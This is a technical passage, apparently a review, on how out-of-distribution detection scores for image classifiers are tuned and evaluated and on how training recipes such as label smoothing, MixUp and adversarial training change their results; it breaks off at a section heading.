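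A change in training can affect only the scores that use whatever it changes.

In the table below, "logit scale" marks methods whose score for an image changes when its logits are all multiplied by a constant, and "mean logit" marks methods whose score changes when a constant is added to all of them. "Large activations" marks methods that treat an image's largest activations differently or give them extra weight. "Feature geometry" marks methods that use distances or directions among the penultimate activations, and "lower layers" marks methods that use anything before the penultimate layer.

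| Score | Logit scale | Mean logit | Large activations | Feature geometry | Lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | yes | no | no | no | no |
| ODIN | yes | no | no | no | through the pixel gradient |
| MaxLogit, energy | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| DICE with energy | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| ReAct with energy | yes | yes | yes, clips them | no | no |
| ASH-S or SCALE with energy | yes | yes | yes, through their share of the total | no | no |
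| KNN | no | no | no | yes, directions only | no |
| Mahalanobis | no | no | no | yes | only in the multi-layer version |
| fDBD | partly, offset by the division | no | no | yes | no |
| GRAM | no | no | yes, at high orders | no | yes |
| GradNorm | slightly, through the softmax | no | no | total activation only | no |

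## Tuning the scores and testing whether a training gain carries over

Testing whether the gain from a change in training depends on the score requires applying several scores to networks trained with and without that change. Each network also needs its own setup for each score.

### Setting up a score on one network

The order of the steps matters:

1. Fix the network. Pick the final checkpoint and leave its weights alone from then on.
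2. Recompute every statistic that the score takes from training data. DICE needs new mean activations and a new mask, ReAct a new percentile, KNN new stored vectors, Mahalanobis new class means and a new covariance matrix, fDBD a new overall mean and GRAM new ranges. MSP, MaxLogit, energy and ODIN need nothing here.
3. Choose the score's parameters on validation images.
4. Set the threshold on held-out ID images, usually so that 95% of them pass.
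5. Test on ID images and OOD sets that played no part in the earlier steps.

The threshold is set after the parameters because a new parameter value, such as a different ODIN temperature, changes the range of the scores. The ID images in step 4 should be held out from training, because training images tend to score higher than new ones and would raise the threshold. With 1,000 held-out images, the share of new ID images that pass will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the intended 95%.

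### What there is to tune

MSP and MaxLogit have no parameters to tune. The table lists the parameters of several other scores, with the values that two studies searched: the medical-image benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) and the comparison of 56 training recipes by Krumpl and colleagues.

| Score | Parameter | *OpenMIBOOD* | Krumpl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | temperature $T$ | 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 1, 10, 100, 1000 |
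| ODIN | step size $\varepsilon$ | 0.0014, 0.0028 | 0.0014, 0.0028 |
| Energy | temperature $T$ | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | not tuned |
| DICE | sparsity $p$, in percent | 60 to 95, in steps of 5 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 |
| ReAct | percentile for clipping | 85, 90, 95, 99 | 70, 80, 85, 90, 95, 99 |
| ASH, SCALE | percentile | 65 to 95, in steps of 5 | 65 to 95, in steps of 5 |
| KNN | neighbour $k$ | 11 values from 1 to 1000 | 50, 100, 200, 500, 1000 |

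Neither study includes $\varepsilon=0$ in its search, so ODIN's input step is never switched off. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang, Li and Srikant found that the best $\varepsilon$ for five sets of real photographs ranged from 0 to 0.0011, all below the smallest value in the table. Such a coarse search may partly explain why ODIN does poorly in recent comparisons.

### The leak in ODIN's original protocol

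Liang, Li and Srikant tuned ODIN separately for every OOD test set. They tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes on 1,000 random images from the set, kept the pair with the lowest FPR95, and tested it on the remaining images. The tuning and test images did not overlap, but they came from the same source, so a user tuning ODIN this way would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive.

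The chosen settings differed between sets. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best step was 0.0018 for resized LSUN scenes and 0.0038 for cropped ones, and the best temperature was 1000 for photographs but 1 for random noise. A detector in use needs one setting for all of them. Zhang and colleagues list tuning separately for each set among the field's erroneous practices and say it leads to overoptimistic results.

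An appendix to the ODIN paper shows roughly how much worse ODIN performs when its parameters are tuned on a different out-of-distribution set from the one it is tested on. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, FPR95 for cropped LSUN was 8.1% with parameters tuned on that set and 13.8% with parameters tuned on any of the others. For resized Tiny ImageNet, it was 7.5% with parameters tuned on that set and 14.9% with parameters tuned on cropped LSUN. MSP was at about 40% on both, so ODIN kept most of its advantage. Liang, Li and Srikant conclude that the choice of tuning set appears to be unimportant, but the test was weak because every set except cropped LSUN led to the same temperature and step size.

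### How Generalized ODIN avoids OOD images

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, fix the temperature at 1000, where its benefit has levelled off, and choose the step size from ID images alone. They take the step that gives held-out ID images the highest total score:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_\varepsilon \sum_{x \in \text{ID validation}} S(\tilde x_\varepsilon)$$

Here $\tilde x_\varepsilon$ is the image after a step of size $\varepsilon$. They try six values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.0025 to 0.08, and suggest halving the best one if this coarse search might have overshot.

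The idea relies on ODIN's observation that the step raises ID scores more than OOD scores, but the formula measures only the increase in ID scores. To first order, every score rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the formula favors larger steps until the linear approximation stops holding on ID images. It therefore selects a step size near that point, where the gap between ID and OOD scores is not necessarily widest.

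The next table compares the two ways of tuning on DenseNets. All values are FPR95.

| Training data | OOD set | MSP | ODIN, tuned on the OOD set | ODIN, tuned on ID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 43.7 | 3.8 | 40.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 |
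| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 76.3 | 58.8 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all of ODIN's advantage over MSP disappears when it is tuned without OOD images. But some of the gap between tuning with and without them must come from differences between the networks or the searches. Hsu and colleagues copied the fourth column from the Mahalanobis paper, which used separately trained networks, and in two of the CIFAR-100 rows ODIN does better without access to the OOD set.

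The new protocol also leaks test data, though less than the old one, because the same ID images are used to select the step and as the ID half of the test. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues against this double use because it may inflate results. The effect is probably small here, since only one parameter is tuned, over six candidates.

Generalized ODIN changes the classifier as well as tuning the score. It adds a second output $g(x)$, between 0 and 1, and computes each logit as a quotient, $f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x)$. An ordinary classifier's probabilities assume that the input is familiar, so they can look confident even when it probably isn't. For example, if an image has a 0.1 probability of being familiar and a 0.09 probability of being both familiar and a dog, then the probability of "dog" given familiarity is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. Hsu and colleagues hope that $h_i$ will learn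 to behave like the 0.09 and $g$ like the 0.1, although nothing in the loss forces this split. They use the largest $h_i$ as the score.

With a cosine similarity for $h_i$, Generalized ODIN's FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet fell to 4.2% for CIFAR-10 and 6.7% for CIFAR-100. It did worse when only the classes differed. Hsu and colleagues trained on photographs of 173 DomainNet classes and used those of the other 172 as the OOD set. Generalized ODIN's AUROC was 69.8%, compared with 75.1% for MSP on an ordinary classifier.

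### OpenOOD's validation rules

For the CIFAR datasets, OpenOOD v1.5 uses 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 reserved classes for validation. For ImageNet, it uses 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. It selects the parameter value with the highest AUROC on these images and must use that same value for every OOD test set.

This removes the worst of the leak, but not all of it. The rest of Tiny ImageNet is a near-OOD test set for CIFAR, and the rest of OpenImage-O is a far-OOD test set for ImageNet. The tuning images therefore come from the same source as some of the test images and look broadly similar to them. For ImageNet, all the tuning images come from a far-OOD dataset.

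Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of tuning images can change which detector performs best. They propose holding out some of the training classes, training new networks on the rest, and tuning the score to separate the two groups. They then apply the chosen parameters to the original network. The table compares this method with two substitutes for OOD images that take less compute, Gaussian noise and ID images with small adversarial changes. All values are test AUROC.

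| Score | Training data and OOD set | Noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 69.80 | 75.13 | 78.16 |
| ASH | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 73.33 | 80.98 | 76.28 |
| KNN | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 92.42 | 92.42 | 92.48 |
| KNN | ImageNet, iNaturalist | 63.79 | 86.37 | 85.99 |
| ReAct | ImageNet, iNaturalist | 96.07 | 92.40 | 94.88 |

KNN has a single parameter that hardly matters on CIFAR-10, but a poor choice worsens results by 22 points on ImageNet. Tuning ReAct on noise works well on ImageNet but badly on CIFAR-100.

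Tuning on held-out classes also compares well with tuning on OpenOOD's validation images. For ReAct on ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC was 77.44% with held-out classes and 77.38% with OpenOOD's images, while far-OOD AUROC was 92.64% with held-out classes and 93.67% with OpenOOD's images. A small loss on far-OOD is expected, since held-out classes are near-OOD by construction. But the method needs many extra networks, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet in these experiments, and comparing two training recipes would require a separate set for each.

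### Known objects in the test sets

Careful tuning doesn't help if the test images are mislabeled. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images they sampled from Places, one of the four standard far-OOD sets for ImageNet. Some Places categories are ImageNet classes under another name, such as "hayfield" for "hay". Other images happen to include an ImageNet object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

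Such images make FPR95 hard to interpret. On a ResNet-50, ReAct accepted only about a third of the Places images. If about 60% of the Places images contain a known object, ReAct must have rejected at least two in five of those that do. Part of its good result on Places therefore comes from rejecting images of objects that the network was trained to recognise.

As with the zebra stripes in Textures, a network can be penalised for a correct prediction. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox that counts as OOD, although the oranges in the background belong to an ImageNet class. A strong vision transformer confidently recognises the oranges and is penalised, while a weaker ResNet-50 misses them and is credited with detecting an OOD image. A training change that improves recognition of background objects could therefore appear to worsen OOD detection.

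The size of the distortion also differs between scores. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from a sample of Species, a set of animal, plant and fungus photographs, the transformer's FPR95 improved by 25.6% with MSP and by 33.2% with Mahalanobis distance, so a comparison on the original images would have understated Mahalanobis's advantage over MSP.

To avoid such errors, NINCO excludes any class that fits even one keyword of an ImageNet class. For example, it leaves out Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has a class "orangutan", even though the scientific name listed for that class refers to the Bornean species. NINCO also excludes every image in which an object from an ImageNet class could not be ruled out.

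The ID data also has errors, but Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed only 1.3% of ImageNet's validation images as OOD. These images should affect the threshold much less than contamination affects Places or SSB-hard.

### Measuring whether a gain carries over

To test a training change, train networks with and without it, keeping the architecture, data and everything else the same, and repeat both with several random seeds. Then set up every score on every network and compare the gains. If $F_s$ is the FPR95 of score $s$, averaged over seeds, its gain is

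$$G_s = F_s(\text{old training}) - F_s(\text{new training})$$

A gain carries over from score A to score B if both $G_A$ and $G_B$ are positive by more than the variation between seeds can explain. If FPR95 has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs and each average covers $n$ runs, a gain has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For MSP on CIFAR-100, where $\sigma$ was about 6 points, this is about 5 points with three runs per recipe, so AUROC is worth reporting too.

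Here is an invented example:

| | FPR95, old training | FPR95, new training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Score B | 25 | 22 | 3 |

A paper that used only score A would report a gain of 30 points. With score B the gain is 3 points, which could easily be noise, so there is little evidence that the gain carries over to B. The better score also changes from B under the old training to A under the new training.

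Someone choosing a detector should compare the best pair of training and score before and after the new training is introduced. The best pair was the old training with score B, at 25%, and is now the new training with score A, at 20%. The user has to weigh this 5-point gain against the time and compute needed to retrain and any loss of accuracy on the known classes. If accuracy fell by 2 points, many users would keep the old network and score B.

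Real gains can even become losses. Zhang and colleagues tested RegMixup on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. RegMixup trains on blends of two images as well as on the originals.

| Training | Accuracy | MSP AUROC, near / far | ASH AUROC, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.37 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.38 / 93.90 |
| RegMixup | 87.25 | 84.13 / 90.81 | 79.38 / 92.74 |

RegMixup improves accuracy and both MSP results but lowers both ASH results. RegMixup with MSP is the best pair for near-OOD images, and ordinary training with ASH is the best for far-OOD images.

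The amount of training data can have a similar effect. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared scores on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets without tuning on OOD images. With the full training sets, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs. With a tenth of the data, it did so on only 3, probably because estimating a covariance matrix takes many images. Tuning both scores on OOD images made the reversal smaller: Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC on 11 pairs with the full training sets and on 6 with a tenth of the data.

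### Comparisons that mislead

Reusing the old network's score parameters on the new network is an easy mistake. If new training halves every logit, energy at $T=1$ ranks images exactly as energy at $T=2$ did before, so keeping the temperature fixed means comparing two different scores. This is a particular problem with logit normalisation. Krumpl and colleagues retuned every adjustable score for each of their 56 networks, because default values usually come from a standard training recipe and would favour it. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* likewise chose parameters separately for each of ten ImageNet networks. Tuning the scores only for the new network is also a mistake, because it favours the new recipe.

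A weak baseline score can make a training method look useful when a better score on the ordinary network would improve detection more. CSI trains a network to tell images apart from altered copies of other images, and has its own score. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured near- and far-OOD AUROCs of 89.51% and 92.00% for CSI, each more than a point above MSP on an ordinary network. But KNN on the same ordinary network beat CSI by about a point on both, and CSI lowered accuracy from 95.06% to 91.16%. Comparing CSI with MSP also changes both the training and the score, so it can't show which produced the gain.

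A training method can raise the far-OOD average while doing worse on near-OOD images. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, Generalized ODIN reached a far-OOD AUROC of 92.33%, compared with 90.13% for MSP with ordinary training. But its near-OOD AUROC was 77.28%, 6 points below MSP's, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The far-OOD gain also depends on the baseline, because KNN and ASH reached 93.16% and 93.90% with ordinary training.

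## How common training recipes change each score

Most classifiers are trained with recipes chosen for accuracy or robustness, not for OOD detection. Label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix affect the logits directly because they change the target probabilities the network learns to match. Other augmentations, longer schedules, contrastive pretraining and adversarial training affect the logits less directly, and most of the evidence on them comes from Krumpl and colleagues' study of 56 ImageNet networks.

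### Label smoothing limits the gap between logits

Ordinary cross-entropy sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class. A softmax probability can approach 1 but never reach it, so training keeps widening the gap between the correct logit and the others. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

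The loss is lowest when the softmax matches these targets, which happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \log\Big(1+\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, this is 4.5 for ten classes and 9.1 for ImageNet's thousand. If the gap grows wider than that, training narrows it again.

Suppose a ten-class network matches the targets on every training image and has a mean logit of 0. Each image then has an MSP of 0.91, a mean gap $U_1$ of 4.5, a maximum logit of 4.1 and an energy score of 4.2, so a clear training photograph of a dog can no longer score higher than a barely recognisable one. Unknown objects don't appear in training, so training doesn't directly limit their logits in the same way.

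*Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports an average energy score of 4 for MNIST digits after label smoothing, close to this prediction if $\alpha$ was 0.1. The paper proposes a loss that keeps rewarding the network for images it already classifies well. With both that loss and label smoothing, the average rose to 12.6, while the score of inputs unlike the training data stayed near 0. FPR95 with Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set fell from 8.10% to 0.95%. Label smoothing therefore seems to harm OOD detection partly by limiting the logits of easy images, at least on this easy pair of datasets.

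### Correct predictions lose the most

Smoothing doesn't lower all top logits equally. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, subtracted the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy from that of the smoothed loss. For the logit of class $k$, the difference is

$$\alpha\Big(\bar\pi_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ given the image. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so smoothing pushes the top logit down harder when the prediction is more likely to be right. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the push is 0.09 for a prediction that is certainly right and 0.03 for one with a 40% chance of being right.

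On a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions had higher top logits than correct ones with the same MSP. Without smoothing, the top logits were about equal. The higher logits hurt the energy score, which equals the top logit plus $\log(1/\mathrm{MSP})$, because a wrong prediction gets a higher score than a correct one with the same MSP. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing made both MSP and energy worse at rejecting mistakes.

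The mean logit doesn't seem to contribute. As with ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient of the smoothed loss sums to zero over the classes, so the mean logit should stay nearly fixed. Xia and colleagues measured an average logit of about 0.003 on ImageNet for $\alpha=0.2$.

These results concern mistakes on known classes. The closest test to OOD detection used ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet's own classes. It mixed 50,889 drawings with 40,000 photographs and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions. With an ordinarily trained network, 1,148 of the accepted predictions were for drawings, and 6.4% of those were wrong. With $\alpha=0.3$, 2,362 were for drawings, and 27.4% of those were wrong. The drawings differ from the training data in appearance but not in class, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that images of unknown classes would also move up the confidence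 ranking.

ODIN should lose one of its advantages on a network trained with label smoothing. A high temperature helps because the gaps between an ID image's top logit and its other logits are uneven, as when "cat" comes close behind "dog". Smoothed targets treat all wrong classes alike, which makes these gaps more even and leaves less for the temperature to correct. ODIN then ranks images mainly by their mean gap, which smoothing has pushed towards the same value for every ID image.

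The effect on DICE is harder to predict. Label smoothing keeps the full logits near their targets by balancing positive and negative contributions, and DICE removes many of the negative ones. The masked logits of ID images could then spread out again, which might help separate them from OOD images or might only add noise.

### Tests of label smoothing on OOD images

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained the same Wide ResNet on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different values of $\alpha$. Every value lowered AUROC, and larger values lowered it more. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC fell steeply once $\alpha$ passed the value at which the network's confidence best matched its accuracy. Smoothing at that value improved accuracy on all three datasets, so anyone choosing $\alpha$ by accuracy or calibration would have lost some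 detection performance.

Lee and Cheon don't name the score, which was probably MSP, so their experiment can't show whether the loss also appears with ODIN, energy or DICE. The argument from the limited gap suggests that it should appear with ODIN and energy, but no one seems to have compared networks that differ only in $\alpha$ using any of the three scores.

One explanation for why label smoothing hurts OOD detection is that it is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy plus a term that pulls each prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. Methods that train on outliers apply the same term to OOD images to lower the model's confidence on them. Label smoothing applies it to ID images, which makes them harder to tell apart from OOD images.

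Soft targets aren't always harmful, though. Lee and Cheon also trained student networks on a mixture of the true labels and the output probabilities of a teacher network, and the students had about the same AUROC as their teachers. Label smoothing is probably more harmful because it gives every wrong class the same fixed value for every image, whereas a teacher's probabilities vary between wrong classes and from image to image.

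### MixUp and CutMix

MixUp trains on pixel averages of two images, weighted $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and uses the same weights as the targets for their two classes. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and sets the targets by each image's share of the area. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that MixUp implicitly performs label smoothing, so it should limit the logits too.

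A simplified calculation shows how strong the limit can be. Suppose each original image gives its own class a logit of $a$ and the other class 0, and blending two images blends their activations in the same proportions. Because the last layer is linear, a blend with $\lambda=0.7$ has logits of $0.7a$ and $0.3a$, a gap of $0.4a$. Matching the targets requires a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, so $a$ must be about 2.1. The remaining classes should get almost no probability, which pushes $a$ up, but training on blends still favours much smaller logits than training on the originals.

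Krumpl and colleagues measured the penultimate activations of four of their ResNet-50 networks. One is the standard model, and the other three use MixUp, CutMix and "TorchVision 2" respectively. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging the weights over training. The table's middle columns are relative to the standard model, and the last two give FPR95 with iNaturalist as the OOD set.

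| Training | Accuracy | Total variance of activations | Mean length of activations | Spread of lengths divided by their mean | FPR95, MaxLogit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.7 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 2.2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

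Accuracy improves from row to row while both scores get much worse. Shorter activations alone can't explain the worse scores, because halving every logit leaves the order of the maximum logits unchanged. The fifth column shows that the lengths of ID activations, relative to their average, vary more than twice as much with TorchVision 2 as with standard training. Wang and colleagues attribute the good results of MaxLogit and energy to ID images having longer activations than OOD images. If the lengths vary more among ID images, more ID images will have activations as short as those of OOD images.

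ReAct's performance drops even more than MaxLogit's. Krumpl and colleagues found that the activation pattern ReAct relies on gradually changes under MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2.

The results for ODIN, energy and DICE under each recipe appear only in plots, without numbers. MaxLogit is the closest substitute for energy, although energy may well do worse than MaxLogit when logits are small. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives one input a top logit of 15 and another a top logit of 10, and all other logits are 0. The energy scores are then 15.0 and 10.0. If training divides every logit by 3, the top logits become 5 and 3.3, but the energy scores become 7.05 and 6.93. The other 999 logits now contribute most of the sum of exponentials in the energy score, so a small difference in their level between the two inputs could reverse the ranking.

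TorchVision 2 may well produce logits in this range. Its calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, is 41%. The network is right 81% of the time, so most of that error must come from confidence that is too low. A lower temperature would restore the top logit's influence, but Krumpl and colleagues didn't tune the energy score's temperature.

DICE may also do worse with TorchVision 2 because the share of activations close to zero is about 100 times as large as in the standard network. Among equal weights, DICE first drops those whose unit has the lowest average activation over all classes. Suppose one unit has an activation of 3 for a single class out of 1,000 and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.003, while another has an activation of 0.5 for every class. DICE drops the first unit's weights before the second's, although the first unit is far more useful for recognising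 its class. The more a network relies on such specialised units, the more of its useful weights DICE will remove. This follows from the algorithm, but the published results don't test it.

Keeping the original images in training appears to prevent much of the damage. RegMixup, which does this, has an average AUROC of 88.14% over all 21 scores, compared with 84.13% for MixUp and 89.07% for standard training. Its calibration error is 2.9%, compared with 20.4% for MixUp. MixUp's high calibration error is surprising because *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) lists better calibration among the known benefits of both MixUp and label smoothing.

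### Fifty-six recipes for one network

Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture and training data fixed by using 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet. None of the training recipes was designed to improve OOD detection. The networks include one standard model, 15 from an adversarial training series, 22 trained with various augmentations, 7 with contrastive or other self-supervised pretraining, 10 with improved recipes that combine several techniques, and one whose spatial filters keep their random initial values.

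The eight OOD sets fall into four categories. Five are OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets for ImageNet. MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing) are classed as "extreme", and one set of artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor is classed as "synthetic".

The table gives a selection of the networks, with AUROC and FPR95 averaged over all 21 scores and eight OOD sets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
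|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 | 40.22 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 | 44.60 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18 | 87.29 | 46.45 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
| Improved recipe "A2" | 79.86 | 86.74 | 55.11 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 | 62.90 |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.99 | 84.11 | 50.33 |
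| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.62 | 85.58 | 49.76 |
| SupCon | 77.37 | 79.02 | 63.43 |
| Adversarial, strength 0 | 75.90 | 88.90 | 42.27 |
| Adversarial, strength 1 | 70.50 | 85.99 | 51.61 |
| Adversarial, strength 5 | 56.15 | 74.45 | 71.33 |

Most augmentations hardly affect the average AUROC. AugMix and AutoAugment, which distort each image in various ways but keep its label, are the only two of the 55 alternatives with a higher AUROC than the standard model. The augmented networks that are more accurate than the standard model, excluding MixUp and CutMix, have an average AUROC of 88.3%.

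Longer training changes AUROC slightly, and it can raise or lower it. For MoCo v3, which first learns features without labels, training for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised accuracy by 5.6 points and AUROC by 1.5. For PixMix, which mixes training images with fractals and other patterns, doubling the training schedule raised accuracy slightly but lowered AUROC by 0.8.

SupCon, a contrastive method that uses labels, has one of the lowest averages, but an average over 21 scores is a poor guide to how well the best score for a network performs. For example, the angle-based score of Demirel and colleagues had a much lower FPR95 on their contrastively trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one. Contrastive training may therefore work well with some scores even if it lowers the average.

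The adversarial networks provide the cleanest test. Adversarial training alters each training image within a fixed limit to raise the loss, then trains on the altered image. The series includes a network with a limit of 0, which is trained the same way on unaltered images and is nearly as good as the standard model. AUROC barely changes for very small limits, then falls steadily along with accuracy as the limit grows.

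Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training compresses the gaps between logits, which should harm MSP and ODIN. It probably also harms ODIN's input step, which relies on the network responding strongly to small pixel changes in ID images, because adversarial training weakens that response.

### Does accuracy predict detection?

Several earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues cite comparisons by Vaze and colleagues and by Galil and colleagues. Both covered many architectures but only a few scores, and the second mainly used MSP. Because a larger network can improve both accuracy and detection, such comparisons can't isolate the effect of training.

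Krumpl and colleagues also cite Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who trained networks on partly wrong labels and found that detection got worse as accuracy fell. This link between accuracy and detection came almost entirely from ID images that the network classified correctly. Noisy labels lower accuracy, so the study mostly covers networks with the usual accuracy or less. In work on training with outliers, Wang and colleagues instead found that detection on large datasets got worse as accuracy rose, but they studied a narrower set of models.

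In the ResNet-50 comparison, detection improves with accuracy up to the standard model's accuracy and then declines. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and detection, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, is 0.38 for networks up to the standard model's accuracy, −0.082 for those above it, and 0.04 overall.

These correlations treat every combination of network, score and OOD category as a separate observation. This makes the p-values far smaller than 56 networks can justify. It also weakens the correlations, because most of the variation comes from the choice of OOD set and score. With one average AUROC per network, taken from the full version of the table above, the correlation is 0.76 up to the standard model and −0.58 beyond it, a much clearer decline than the −0.082 obtained from separate observations.

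Both halves depend heavily on which recipes are in the sample. Among the 15 networks of the adversarial series, the correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is 0.96. Among the other 15 networks that are no more accurate than the standard model, it is 0.42, which could easily be due to chance with so few networks. So the rise is mostly evidence that strong adversarial training harms both accuracy and detection.

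The decline in AUROC comes mainly from the difference between two groups of recipes. The 10 improved recipes have an average accuracy of 79.7% and an average AUROC of 81.7%, while the augmented networks just above the standard model in accuracy mostly stay close to its AUROC. Accuracy itself isn't the cause, since eight networks with accuracies between 77.3% and 77.7% have average AUROCs ranging from 79.0% to 89.7%. These networks are SupCon, PixMix with 90 epochs, the improved recipe "A3", AutoAugment, MixUp, AugMix, RandAugment and FastAutoAugment.

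Accuracy does have one direct effect. The AUROC on all ID images is the average of the AUROC on correctly classified images and the AUROC on misclassified ones, weighted by how common each is. Krumpl and colleagues report these figures for three scores across all 56 networks:

| Score | Correct ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD | Correct against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
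| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

If nothing else changed, raising accuracy from the standard model's 76.2% to TorchVision 2's 80.9% would raise AUROC by 1.1 points for MSP and 0.2 for KNN, and leave GRAM's unchanged. These gains are far smaller than the 15-point fall in average AUROC between the same two networks.

With MixUp and CutMix, every score is nearly the same for correctly classified and misclassified images. This fits the explanation that softened targets reduce the difference in confidence between right and wrong predictions.

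### Which scores depend most on the recipe

Krumpl and colleagues split the variance of AUROC among its possible sources. The OOD category accounts for 34.22%, mostly because near-OOD images are hard to detect. The interaction between network and score is second at 21.05%, which reflects how much the ranking of the scores changes from one network to another. The choice of network alone accounts for 9.69% and the choice of score alone for 7.08%, so the right pairing matters more than both together.

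Part of the interaction's share can arise by chance, because there are over a thousand combinations of network and score. Judging by the leftover variance, chance accounts for about 2.5 of the 21 percentage points. The share also depends on which tests are included. It rises to about a third without the near-OOD sets, on which most scores do poorly, and falls to 16.5% without the far-OOD sets. Each recipe has only one network, so the interaction includes differences between training runs as well as between recipes.

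SCALE has the best mean rank of the 21 scores, at 5.15 (95% interval 4.08 to 6.22). GRAM has a mean rank of 6.54, with a narrower interval of 5.84 to 7.24. ASH, fDBD and NNGuide, which combines energy with similarity to stored training images, also rank near the top, while MSP ranks in the lower part. SCALE's results vary widely between recipes, so its good average does not rule out poor results on some networks.

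DICE, ReAct, ASH, SCALE and GradNorm all do best, or nearly so, on the standard network. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that these scores are too specialised for standard training, which their designers probably used when developing them. The standard network has the third-highest average of all 56 networks, so most scores should do well on it, and the size of the drop on other networks is better evidence of specialisation. On average, GRAM loses only 1.74 points of AUROC compared with the standard network, and fDBD loses 2.17. As network accuracy rises beyond the standard level, SCALE and ReAct get markedly worse, while GRAM hardly changes.

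A score computed close to the logits isn't necessarily fragile. GEN, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probability, uses only the network's output, yet its performance also declines very little as accuracy rises above the standard model's. Among less accurate models, GEN's performance depends strongly on accuracy, as MSP's does.

The tuning affects how far these rankings apply in practice. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the adjustable scores for each network, so outdated parameters can't explain why ReAct and SCALE do worse under the newer recipes. But they followed OpenOOD's rules, so the tuning used OOD images from the same source as one of the test sets. A user without such images might choose worse parameters and see a larger drop in performance. GRAM needed no tuning, so its results should depend less on having these images. The search for DICE always dropped at least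 10% of the weights, so DICE could never revert to the plain energy score where the mask did harm.

Krumpl and colleagues recommend KNN, GRAM or Relative Mahalanobis for networks trained with strong regularisation. This seems a sensible starting point for a ResNet-50, though stable results can still be poor. KNN and Relative Mahalanobis did much worse than ReAct and SCALE on the standard ResNet-50 in several of the earlier comparisons.

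### Feature geometry as a guide

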